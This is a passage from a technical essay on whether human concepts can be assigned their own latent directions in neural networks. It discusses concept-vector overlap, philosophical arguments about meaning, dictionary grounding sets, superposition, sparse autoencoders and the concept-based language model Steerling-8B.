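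Axes at right angles, like those of concept whitening, do not magnify errors, but they may not point along the concepts. Suppose that the vectors for "bed" and "pillow" are 60 degrees apart. The axes must be 90 degrees apart, so if both move outwards equally, each ends up 15 degrees from its concept. Any other division leaves one of them further off. A state of length 1 that points exactly along "bed" then has a reading of cos 15°, or 0.97, on the bed axis and sin 15°, or 0.26, on the pillow axis, although it contains no pillow. For two concepts with a cosine of 0.99, each axis would be 41 degrees off.

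### Overlap in trained models

How much this matters depends on how close concept vectors are in real networks. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, computed vectors for 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones, had vectors in similar directions. When the researchers added the "necktie" vector to a face's state in an image generator, the new picture could show a moustache or glasses as well as a tie. *ICON decomposition* (2026) traces the problem to methods that analyse one concept at a time. The estimate for a concept can then include the contribution of others that occur with it, and a concept that the model never used can seem important.

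Erogullari and colleagues then adjusted all 40 vectors together, with a penalty for every pair that was not at right angles. The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they detected their attributes nearly as well as before. In one network, detection improved most for "pale skin" and declined most for "young". The new "necktie" vector added a tie with much less effect on the rest of the face than the original had. A very heavy penalty, however, made detection much worse overall.

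They also tested whether making concept vectors perpendicular makes it safer to remove a concept. They added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so a network learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. They then added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, so the box and the timestamp were correlated. Removing the original "timestamp" direction from the activations helped only slightly when every photograph had a timestamp, and clearly reduced accuracy on photographs without one. Removing the perpendicular version worked well in both cases. This is encouraging for short lists of concepts, but the method assumes far more dimensions than concepts.

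In language models, the vectors for some concepts are much closer together. Scherbakov and colleagues used AI to generate roughly two million short stories in pairs. Both stories in a pair had the same setting, but one showed a concept and the other showed its opposite. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the model's average state on the opposite stories from its average state on the concept's stories. The vectors for warmth and empathy had a cosine of 0.943, so estimating how much of each is in a state could magnify errors about fourfold.

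Warmth and empathy seem to have different directions. When Scherbakov and colleagues computed each concept's vector twice, from separate halves of its stories, the two versions typically had a cosine of at least 0.994. With only 128 stories on each side, two versions of the same concept's vector had a typical cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which is lower than the cosine between warmth and empathy. These less precise vectors could still distinguish a concept from its opposite almost perfectly, so accurate detection is poor evidence that a vector is precise enough to serve as an axis.

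Some of the overlap reflects what the words mean to people, so better measurement would not remove all of it. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from the activations of two Llama models. They compared the axes with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on the same scales. The more strongly two scales were correlated in the survey, the higher the cosine between their axes tended to be.

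The top three directions accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger. If the axes were at right angles, any three directions would account for at most 9.4%. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's state along one axis, the model's ratings of the word on other scales also shifted, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes. Forcing such axes apart could discard something true that the model has learned. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* therefore treats correlation as a fault only when it exceeds the correlation in the data, as when a model predicts a beard because a man is bald. Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores also penalize only this excess.

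Less closely related concepts overlap less. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) represents each concept by ten directions and measures overlap by the mean squared cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones. The overlap was about 0.19 between sentiment and politics, 0.20 between politics and depression, and 0.34 between sentiment and depression. These numbers look small because they are squared, and 0.19 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.44. Even so, removing the sentiment directions left at least 80% of the structure of the other two concepts intact. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified concepts consistently well until the correlation between a pair in the training data passed 0.5. One type of sparse autoencoder worked even when the correlation was complete.

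### Which conditions of a well-posed problem fail

If there are more concepts than dimensions, the same latent vector can be written as different combinations of concept vectors. Choosing fewer concepts than dimensions can make that combination unique, but then some latent vectors can't be written as a combination at all. For example, 1,036 linearly independent concept vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space leave 3,060 dimensions uncovered.

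Entailment alone breaks none of the three conditions. Each of the five cases from stone to cat has exactly one set of coordinates, and small errors stay small if the vectors are well separated. The other 11 combinations of values describe nothing, which is a problem for anyone who wants to edit one concept at a time. But exact sums, such as animal = vertebrate + invertebrate, break uniqueness, because many different sets of vectors would produce the same states.

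Correlation between concepts does not prevent a state from having unique coordinates, but it can make those coordinates unstable if it brings the concepts' vectors close together. The instability is mild when the cosine similarity between the vectors is 0.5 and severe when it is 0.99. Concepts that tend to occur together, such as beds and pillows, can therefore share a usable basis. Measuring how much of each of two near-synonyms, such as warmth and empathy, a state contains would require very precise vectors and very little noise in the activations.

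## The second objection: concepts are defined through one another and through relations

Some critics doubt that a concept can be matched with a vector independently of other concepts, even if the latent space has room for every concept on an engineer's list and the vectors are well separated. In their view, the meaning of "parent" depends partly on its link to "child", and the meaning of "barrier" depends partly on what is blocking what. Assigning latents one concept at a time would then leave out something essential about each.

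### Meaning one term at a time

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, by the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951), is the classic attack on term-by-term meaning. It rejects two beliefs. The first is that a sharp line divides analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, from synthetic truths, which hold because of the facts. On this view, "mothers are female" is analytic and "mothers worry" is synthetic. The second belief, reductionism, is that every meaningful statement is equivalent to one built from terms for immediate experience.

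Early reductionists wanted a counterpart in experience for every term, much as a concept bottleneck model has a unit for every label. Quine thought this was needlessly strict, because a translator can work with whole statements instead. For example, "The average family has 1.8 children" means that the number of children divided by the number of families is 1.8, and no family corresponds to "the average family". In *Epistemology Naturalized*, Quine (1969) describes the same approach to physical objects. Philosophers translate sentences about bodies into sentences about sense impressions without equating the bodies with anything. A model could be legible in this way too. The model in Christiano and colleagues' example has no latent for the diamond's location, but an inspector can still work out the location from the model.

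Quine's rejection of the analytic–synthetic distinction causes more trouble. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's content is its role in reasoning, which includes what leads a person to apply it and what she then concludes. A sharp distinction would limit that role by including the inference from "mother" to "female" but not the one from "mother" to "worries". Without it, a defender of conceptual roles needs another reason to include one inference and exclude the other. Including every inference leads to semantic holism. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, describe this as the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all her others, so that what she means by "dog" depends on what she means by "lightbulb".

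The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore consider holism intolerable. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), they imagine two people. One believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. If every belief helps define a concept, the two have different concepts of Nebraska, and it is hard to see how they could agree or disagree about the place.

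Strict holism is also too broad to be a useful objection to one latent per concept. It implies that no latent could exactly match a human concept, but it also implies that no two people with different beliefs have exactly the same concepts. Such people can still ask each other questions and understand the answers. A critic therefore needs a narrower claim about which concepts depend on which.

### Circles in the dictionary

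Dictionaries make the narrower claim measurable. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) turned four English dictionaries into graphs. Each word is a point, with an arrow to every word whose definition uses it. The study left out function words such as "if" and "his", ignored word order, and used only a word's first meaning for each part of speech. A reader can learn a word from its definition if she already knows, or can learn in the same way, every word in the definition. A grounding set is a set of words from which she can learn all the others.

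A toy dictionary with four entries shows how this works:

- mother: a female parent
- daughter: a female child
- parent: someone who has a child
- child: someone who has a parent

"Female" has no entry, so the reader must already know it. If she knows only that word, looking up "parent" leads her to "child", which leads back to "parent". Knowing either of those words as well breaks the circle. From {female, parent} she can learn "child" and "mother", and then "daughter". From {female, child} she can learn "parent" and "daughter", and then "mother".

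Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues removed words that had no definitions. For the remaining words, a set is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle. If the reader knows no word in some circle, she can't learn any of the words in it, because each one's definition uses another. If she knows a word in every circle, the unknown words form no circles among themselves, so at least one of them has a definition made up entirely of known words. She can learn that word and repeat the process until she knows them all.

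To find small grounding sets, the researchers first deleted every word that no definition uses, such as "mother" and "daughter" in the toy dictionary, and repeated this until no such words remained. The remaining words form the dictionary's kernel, which is unique. Finding the smallest grounding set inside the kernel is much harder. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing produced sets that were only close to the smallest possible.

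| Dictionary | Words (first meanings) | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Each set is at most about 1.5% of its dictionary. Merriam-Webster's set has 1,396 words, and a layer as wide as Kimi K3's, with 7,168 dimensions, has about five times as many dimensions as it would need to give each word its own axis. The argument that human concepts outnumber dimensions is therefore much weaker if a model or its inspector can build the other concepts from a grounding set.

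However, every dictionary has a vast number of smallest grounding sets, all the same size, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues compare them to the many possible bases of a vector space. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because all bases of a space are the same size, while grounding sets from which no word can be removed can differ in size. Suppose a dictionary defines "colour" as "red, green or blue", and defines each of those as the colour of something the reader already knows. The reader can start from "colour" and learn the other three, or start from those three and learn "colour". No word can be removed from either set, but the first has one word and the second has three.

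Definitions also combine words in ways that weighted sums can't reproduce. "Mother", like "black cat", is a product of two values, in this case "female" and "parent". A later layer could compute it from those two axes, but not by adding them.

Interdefinition is thus less of an obstacle than it seems, because choosing either "parent" or "child" as basic removes the circularity. The dictionary doesn't determine which to choose, but that is a problem only for someone who claims to have found the single correct set of basic concepts. A small grounding set also doesn't show that people build their concepts from one. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think it almost certainly false that people learn a single such set from direct experience and everything else from definitions.

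### What fixes the axes?

Fodor and Lepore raised the same question of choice in a long dispute with the philosopher Paul Churchland about neural networks. In *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), Churchland treats concepts as points, regions or paths in the activation space of a population of neurons, real or artificial. He had earlier given the example of a space for faces, in which each dimension measures a property such as nose width, and similar-looking faces lie close together.

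Fodor and Lepore reply that the similarities depend entirely on which dimensions someone chooses. If the person's weight replaces the width of the nose as a dimension, faces that are close together may no longer look alike. They ask why we should locate apples in a space of colours rather than red in a space of fruits, or define "mother of" through "parent of" rather than the reverse.

They also consider the extreme case in which every concept has its own dimension, as with one latent per concept, and call the resulting theory trivial. A space can represent how concepts relate to its dimensions, but not how the meanings of those dimensions relate to one another. If "dog", "cat" and "mammal" are all dimensions, we learn from the theory only that the "dog" dimension means dog. That seems right as a criticism of a theory of meaning, but it matters little for a tool for inspecting models. A radiologist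 looking at a unit for bone spurs already knows what a bone spur is and wants to know whether the network has found one.

A harder question is what makes a dimension mean what its label says. If a concept gets its content from its position relative to the dimensions, the dimensions must get their content from somewhere else. Fodor and Lepore took Churchland to be appealing to causal links with the world. But if a causal link can make a dimension mean "red", they ask, why can't another make a concept mean "dog" without any space? They add that a dimension of a neural space measures how active a neuron is, while a dimension of a semantic space measures the degree to which something has a property. Evidence about a neural dimension is therefore not automatically evidence about a semantic one.

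Churchland responded by dropping the requirement that networks share axes. Suppose two networks have each learned to sort photographs of faces into four families. Each network has a typical point for each family, and the four points form the corners of a tetrahedron. The networks may have different numbers of units and no axes in common, but if their tetrahedra have the same shape, one will fit exactly over the other. Corners that coincide then have the same meaning, and pairing them requires no labels. For shapes that match only roughly, Churchland takes each pair of corresponding edges, divides the difference between their lengths by the sum, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. If five of the six edges match and the sixth is 5 units long in one network and 6 in the other, the score is 1 − (1/11)/6, or about 0.985.

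The method can fail to settle a translation. A symmetrical tetrahedron fits over an identical one in more than one way, and Churchland accepts that meanings are indeterminate in such cases. He expects this symmetry to be very rare in trained networks. He also accepts that some pairs of networks may have shapes too different for any good match.

Laakso and Cottrell had already tested whether networks agree in this way. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four numerical codes, which stood in for the eyes of different species. They measured the distance between every two samples in each network's hidden layer and correlated these distances between networks. Networks trained on the same code from different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. For three of the four codes, correlations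 between networks trained on different codes were also above 0.8.

In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of about 0.93 if they used the same code, but the correlation between the two codes tested was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low correlation mostly to shorter training. All the networks had learned the same five labels, so their training favored grouping the samples alike. The three codes that led to high agreement were also already fairly similar. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn more generally that comparing similarity structure can mislead researchers about mechanisms.

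In a further objection, Fodor and Lepore imagine one person whose concepts vary in hardness, colour and weight, and another whose concepts also vary in how alive things seem. If the second person thinks that rocks are much more alive than turtles, the two hardly share a concept of rock, even though they agree on the first three dimensions. This refutes the idea that a concept stays the same whenever a smaller space fits inside a larger one. Churchland's distance score handles this case better. If rock and turtle are 2 units apart on the shared dimensions and 4 apart on the new one, the distance between them rises to √20, or about 4.5, and the score falls.

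On balance, Churchland has a workable account of how two networks can represent things alike without sharing dimensions. The networks share a pattern of distances among many concepts. But this doesn't help someone who wants one latent per concept, because no single axis needs to correspond to any of those concepts.

### Ways out of the circle

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has the most direct answer to the problem of arbitrary choice. She argues that all languages share a small stock of meanings, called semantic primes, that nobody can define without circularity. Speakers can paraphrase everything else using these primes, which include "someone", "something", "want", "know", "think", "say", "good", "not" and "because". To lie to someone, for example, is roughly to say something you know is not true because you want the other person to think it is true. If this is right, one grounding set is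 privileged, because it contains the meanings that every language expresses.

Wierzbicka's list grew from 14 primes in 1972 to 65 in later work with Cliff Goddard. Even the smallest grounding set in the table is almost six times as large, though this is weak evidence against her, since lexicographers do not try to minimize their basic vocabulary when they write definitions. A more serious problem with using primes as axes is that meaning depends on how they are arranged. "Ann knows that Bob wants something" and "Bob knows that Ann wants something" contain the same primes in the same amounts. A state that recorded only the amounts could not distinguish the two sentences, so the primes are not a basis in the sense of linear algebra, even if all other meanings can be composed from them.

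The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1970 that interdependent terms need no privileged starting point, because a theory can define them all at once. Suppose that P and C are new terms. We collect everything that the theory claims about them into one long statement T(P, C), put the variables x and y in their place, and define both terms together:

(P, C) = the only pair (x, y) for which T(x, y) is true.

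The definition is not circular, because neither new term appears on its right-hand side. Simultaneous equations work the same way. Together, x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 give x = 6 and y = 4, though neither equation alone gives the value of x or y.

The definition succeeds only if exactly one pair of relations fits. Suppose T contains only "a is a P of b exactly when b is a C of a". P could then mean parent and C child, or the reverse. We can rule out the reverse by adding, in words we already understand, that every P is older than its C. "Older than" and "younger than" still fit, so we add that everyone has exactly two Ps, and continue until one pair is left.

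An engineer could fit a whole concept vocabulary to a model in this way. She would first use labelled examples to match some of the names to latents, then look for a way to assign the remaining names so that the known connections between the concepts hold. Churchland's unlabelled tetrahedra are the extreme case, where no names are fixed in advance. If a tetrahedron is symmetrical, several assignments fit.

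The weak point of Lewis's method is the choice of what goes into T. If T contains every belief, the meaning of each term again depends on all of them, and if it contains too few, many assignments will fit. Lewis suggested using platitudes that everyone accepts, and allowed a term to name whatever comes close enough to fitting them. This may be enough for an engineer, though it doesn't restore the sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact that Quine rejected.

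Fodor's own answer, atomism, denies that links between concepts contribute to their content. Brook and Stainton's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* summarises the view as saying that the content of a thought consists only of causal or lawful relations between brain states and the world. "Dog" means dog because of its connection to dogs, whatever else a person believes about them. This is the most favourable theory for one latent per concept, since each latent could get its meaning separately. Engineers assume something close to it when they train a unit on labelled examples.

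But a latent usually has reliable connections to several things at once. The "airplane" axis that Chen and colleagues found in an early layer responded to airplanes and to other pale objects against blue. An engineer can test what the axis responds to, for example by showing the network an airplane parked on grass, but an atomist still has to explain which of these things it represents. Atomism also doesn't remove the entailments between concepts, so "dog" and "mammal" still could not vary freely.

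### Relations are not features of one object

None of these answers turns a relation into a property of a single thing. *Relational Categories* (Gentner and Kurtz, 2004) contrasts entity categories such as tulip and camel, whose members share many properties, with relational categories such as barrier, gift and bridge, whose members need to share only a relation. A bridge connects two things, which may be river banks, generations or ideas. An object is a gift because someone gave it to someone, whatever its colour or weight.

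Some relational categories name a whole situation, and others name a role in one. Robbery, for example, is a situation involving a thief, goods and a victim, and "thief" names one of its roles. Most theories of categorization represent each category by a list of features, according to *The empirical case for role-governed categories* (Goldwater, Markman and Stilwell, 2011), and role categories fit awkwardly into such theories.

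Relational concepts are common. In informal ratings that Gentner and Kurtz report, about half of the 100 most frequent nouns in a large collection of British English were relational. They also see the difference between relational and object categories as one of degree, and Gentner points out that even object categories, such as tiger, typically include some relational information.

People seem to handle entity and relational categories differently. In a study by Kurtz and Gentner, participants given four minutes to list examples of a category produced an average of 23.2 for entity categories such as fruit and vehicle, but only 14.2 for relational ones such as trap, barrier and shield. Kurtz and Gentner also describe an experiment in which Kloos and Sloutsky taught people artificial categories. People learned entity categories better from examples, and relational categories better from an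 explicit rule. Engineers train concept units on labelled examples, so this is a reason to check relational labels especially carefully, although results about people may not carry over to networks.

The main difficulty is logical, and better training would not remove it. A property has one value for each object, while a two-place relation has one value for each ordered pair of objects. Consider two possible families made up of the same four people:

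| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Who is whose parent | Ann of Cal, Bob of Dee | Ann of Dee, Bob of Cal |
| Who is a parent | Ann, Bob | Ann, Bob |
| Who has a parent in the group | Cal, Dee | Cal, Dee |

Latents that record only whether each person is a parent and whether she has a parent would take the same values in both families. They therefore can't be used to determine whether Ann is Cal's parent, which is true in only one of the families. The toy dictionary also depends on who is whose parent. A reader can learn "child" from "parent" because Cal is a child of Ann exactly when Ann is a parent of Cal. If she knew only which people are parents, she could not tell who is whose child.

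We can turn the relation "is a parent of" into a property by naming the child. "Is a parent of Cal" is true or false of one person at a time, but we then need a separate property for every possible child. With four people there are 12 ordered pairs of different people, and with 100 there are 9,900, more than the number of dimensions in a layer of Kimi K3. "Is a parent of someone" needs only one property, but it leaves out whose parent the person is.

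Some relations need no latents of their own because they follow from properties. The heights of 100 people determine the answers to all 9,900 questions of the form "Is A taller than B?", so an inspector could read that relation from the latents for height. Other relations do not follow from the properties that a typical vocabulary contains. For example, a description of a watch and separate descriptions of the people involved do not determine who gave the watch to whom.

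For the same reason, a complete set of accurate object detectors would not be enough to inspect the hypothetical vault. Units for "diamond", "guard" and "thief" could all be correctly active whether the guard was taking the diamond from the thief or the thief was taking it from the guard. To tell these cases apart, the inspector needs latents that record who fills which role, or a procedure that recovers the roles from the rest of the state.

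## Keeping a direction for each concept and giving up independence

Recording who does what to whom takes more latents than recording which things are present, so including relations adds to an already long vocabulary. One response is to stop requiring the concepts to form a basis. Each concept still has its own direction, and a state is still a weighted sum of concept vectors, but there may be many times more vectors than dimensions. People who take this view accept the counting argument, but reply that only a few concepts apply to any one input, which can make up for the lack of independence.

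### More directions than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can learn such an arrangement without anyone designing it in. The network in its smallest example compressed five numbers into two and was trained to recover all five. Each number stood for one feature of an imaginary input, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

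When every feature was always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues called this superposition.

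Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. The network can remove these by setting all readings below a threshold to zero. Serious confusion arises only when several features are active together, which is rare if the features are sparse. If each of the five is independently active 10% of the time, at most one is active 92% of the time.

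Wide layers make the overlap much smaller. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. For two random unit vectors, the cosine is typically around 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. The probability that it is further than ε from zero is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). Among N random vectors there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than

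N² exp(−dε²/2).

The expected number of bad pairs is at most 1 when N is no larger than exp(dε²/4). If it is below 1, some choice of N vectors has no bad pairs. With 7,168 dimensions and ε = 0.1, N can be as large as about 60 million. A layer as wide as Kimi K3's could therefore hold about 500 directions for every synset in Open English Wordnet, with every pair within six degrees of a right angle.

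The space therefore has plenty of room if each concept needs only one straight direction, which is doubtful for some concepts, such as the days of the week. But the calculation uses vectors chosen to be well separated, and trained models also contain vectors that are close together. Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 between the vectors for warmth and empathy.

### When sparse coordinates are unique

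An overcomplete set gives every state infinitely many descriptions, but often only one of them is short. Let all the vectors in a dictionary have length one, and let m be the largest absolute cosine between any two. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that if a state has a description with fewer than

(1 + 1/m)/2

active vectors, every other description of it uses more vectors.

To prove this, suppose two different lists of weights give the same state. Subtracting one list from the other gives a weighted sum equal to zero. Let s be the number of vectors with nonzero weights in this sum, and let a be the largest absolute value of those weights. In the dot product of the sum with the vector that has the largest weight, that vector contributes a in absolute value, and the other s − 1 must cancel it. Each of them has a weight of at most a and a cosine of at most m, so together they contribute at most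 (s − 1)ma. Therefore a ≤ (s − 1)ma, so s is at least 1 + 1/m. The two lists must have at least that many nonzero weights between them, so if one has fewer than half that number, the other has more than half.

For the three vectors at 120 degrees, the cosine between each pair is −1/2, so m is 1/2 and the limit is 1.5. Only descriptions with one active vector are therefore guaranteed to be the unique shortest. The point (1, 0) has one shortest description, lamp 1, since bed −1 and curtain −1 gives the same point but uses two vectors. The guarantee fails with two active vectors, and the point (0, √3) has three equally short descriptions: bed 1 and curtain −1, lamp 1 and bed 2, and lamp −1 and curtain −2.

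Of those three descriptions, only "lamp 1, bed 2" has no negative weights. If we also assume, reasonably, that concepts are never present in negative amounts, every point in this plane has exactly one shortest description, even though the concepts don't form a basis.

The guarantee is hard to meet in larger dictionaries. When m is 0.1, it covers at most five active concepts. A single close pair also weakens it for the whole dictionary. If the dictionary includes both warmth and empathy, m is at least 0.943 and the guarantee covers only one active concept. But the guarantee is for the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up, and for random directions they mostly cancel. If 30 random unit vectors are active with weight 1 in 4,096 dimensions, reading one of them with a dot product gives a typical error of √29/64, or about 0.08.

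### Learning the dictionary

The theorem assumes that somebody already has the dictionary. In a trained model nobody does, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to learn the vectors and the weights together. It takes a state x from the finished model and computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, and z says how much of each to use. Training rewards a reconstruction x̂ that is close to x and penalises the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. Some versions keep only the k largest entries instead. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each entry and try to give it a name.

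A dictionary that is sparse and reconstructs states well may not contain the concepts a person would choose. Suppose every input is a blue or red square or circle, and its state is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for colour and one for shape. A dictionary of blue, red, square and circle describes each input with two active vectors and a total weight of 2. A dictionary of blue square, blue circle, red square and red circle needs only one vector, with a weight of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct every state perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the second, which has no entry for "blue".

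Sparse autoencoders trained on real models also don't yield a single set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 entries and were trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, runs shared only about 30% of their features. Versions that penalised the total weight were more stable than versions that kept the k largest entries.

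In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes. The smaller dictionaries were incomplete, because some entries in the larger ones captured information they had missed. But when the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the vectors of a larger dictionary, many of the vectors broke down into parts. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into parts related to scientists, Germany and famous people. No size gave a dictionary that was both complete and made of indivisible units.

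One reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one, just as a space has many bases. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a practical way to divide up the space, not as a full list of what the model uses. That suits someone exploring a model, but an inspector checking whether "tampering" is active would want an answer that doesn't depend on a random seed.

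Other researchers have tried to make the dictionaries more consistent. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, built each dictionary vector from averages of actual data points, which made dictionaries for image models more stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) matched features from different runs on a language model and reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with a suitable design. This is encouraging, but a cosine of 0.80 is an angle of 37 degrees, and two vectors that far apart could give quite different readings of the same state.

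### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI company, took the opposite approach and chose the names before training the model. Its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, is the largest attempt to build a human vocabulary into a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The company is reporting on its own product, so its favourable results need more scrutiny than an outside group's would. The same applies to its criticism of rival methods. For example, an earlier version of the paper cites work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which partly random sparse autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests.

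Steerling-8B first processes text through 32 layers, which produce a state h with 4,096 entries for each token. An ordinary language model would pass h straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts, whose names Guide Labs fixed in advance. The second, û, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no names during training. The residual ε is what remains of h. The output layer scores each possible token by taking the dot product of h̄ with a vector for that token. Each score is therefore a sum of contributions from individual concepts and the residual. This lets a person inspecting the model rank the concepts by how much they raised the score of a word such as "bank".

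The model has about 33 concept vectors for every dimension. The discovered concepts are even more crowded, because Guide Labs saved memory by storing their vectors as a product of two smaller matrices of rank 256. All 101,196 vectors therefore lie in a subspace of at most 256 dimensions. At least two of them must have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.062 or more, so Donoho and Elad's condition can guarantee a unique decomposition only when at most eight discovered concepts are active. The finished model uses up to 128 discovered concepts for each token, along with up to 32 known ones.

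Sparsity therefore does not guarantee that Steerling-8B's coordinates are the only short description of a state. An inspector always gets the same weights for the same state because two small networks compute them from h. Whether each weight reflects the concept it is labeled with depends on how Guide Labs trained those networks.

Madsen and colleagues' design gives each concept its own vector, so researchers don't have to search for the vectors afterwards. Madsen and colleagues say this "sidesteps superposition", but the vectors greatly outnumber the dimensions and have to overlap, which is what Elhage and colleagues mean by superposition.

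### How the concepts are trained

Training combines four losses. The first penalizes the model for failing to predict missing tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, and it makes these predictions from h̄.

The second loss compares the known concepts with labels. The labels apply to whole passages and do not mark which words express a concept. If the concept's weight at token t is kₜ, a number between 0 and 1, the model's estimate that the concept appears somewhere in the passage is

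1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ).

Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give an estimate of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the concept is labeled present, the loss falls as this estimate rises, and one token with a weight near 1 is enough to make the loss low. During training, the calculation covers only the tokens that the model has to fill in.

The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reconstruct the part of h that the correctly labelled known concepts leave out. The fourth penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the discovered concepts do not simply repeat the known ones. Like concept whitening, this penalty removes only linear relationships, so the two sets of concepts can still share information nonlinearly.

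Madsen and colleagues also try to limit concept leakage. At the start of training, the output layer receives the known concepts' labels instead of the model's predictions, so it can't use extra information hidden in the predicted weights. The predictions gradually replace the labels, because no labels are available when people use the model. By the end of training, the output layer depends entirely on predicted weights, which can carry extra information because they can take any value between 0 and 1. Parisini and colleagues identified this kind of capacity as one of the main causes of leakage.

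### Choosing and testing the names

No existing labelled list of concepts was large enough for this project, so Guide Labs built one called Atlas. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, about 14 million of them distinct. The researchers grouped these tags into 80,000 clusters, removed about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They also added short lists covering tone, demographic references and topics relevant to alignment. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

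The labels were less accurate when the smaller model assigned them to new passages. An AI judge rated each concept's relevance to its passage on a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present. Concepts derived directly from the original tags averaged 3.50, while those the smaller model assigned averaged 2.94.

The company also tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators reviewed 100 concepts, typically three per concept. They saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with the concept's label, then named the list and rated how clearly it formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%.

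In a second stage, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names taken from different concepts with similar-sounding labels averaged 2.72, and those taken from neighbours in a library classification 2.08. In a direct comparison, an Atlas name beat a human one with probability 0.62.

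This is good evidence that a language model can name groups of related words, although the second stage covered only 34 of more than 33,000 concepts. The result can't be used to assess Steerling-8B's latents, because the words came from labelled passages and didn't depend on the model's training. In a different test that does use the model, researchers take a known concept's vector, find the tokens whose scores it raises most, and ask an AI judge how well those tokens match the concept's name. The finished model's average score was 3.77 out of 5.

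The discovered concepts get their names after training from the tokens they promote. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists examples such as British spellings, typing errors, and words for "you" in six languages. Most discovered concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's vectors, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts. The labels don't determine the discovered concepts' vectors, so a second training run could plausibly produce a different set, as happens with sparse autoencoders.

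### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

According to Madsen and colleagues, 87.6% of the finished model's prediction comes from concepts and 12.4% from the residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), put the concepts' share at over 84%. Both figures count known and discovered concepts together, so a high share could come largely from the 101,196 discovered concepts, which nobody named in advance.

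The measure also ignores whether contributions reinforce or cancel each other. It adds the absolute sizes of the known, discovered and residual contributions to a token's score, then divides the sum of the first two by the total. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is 9/10, but the final score is 2, and the residual accounts for half of it.

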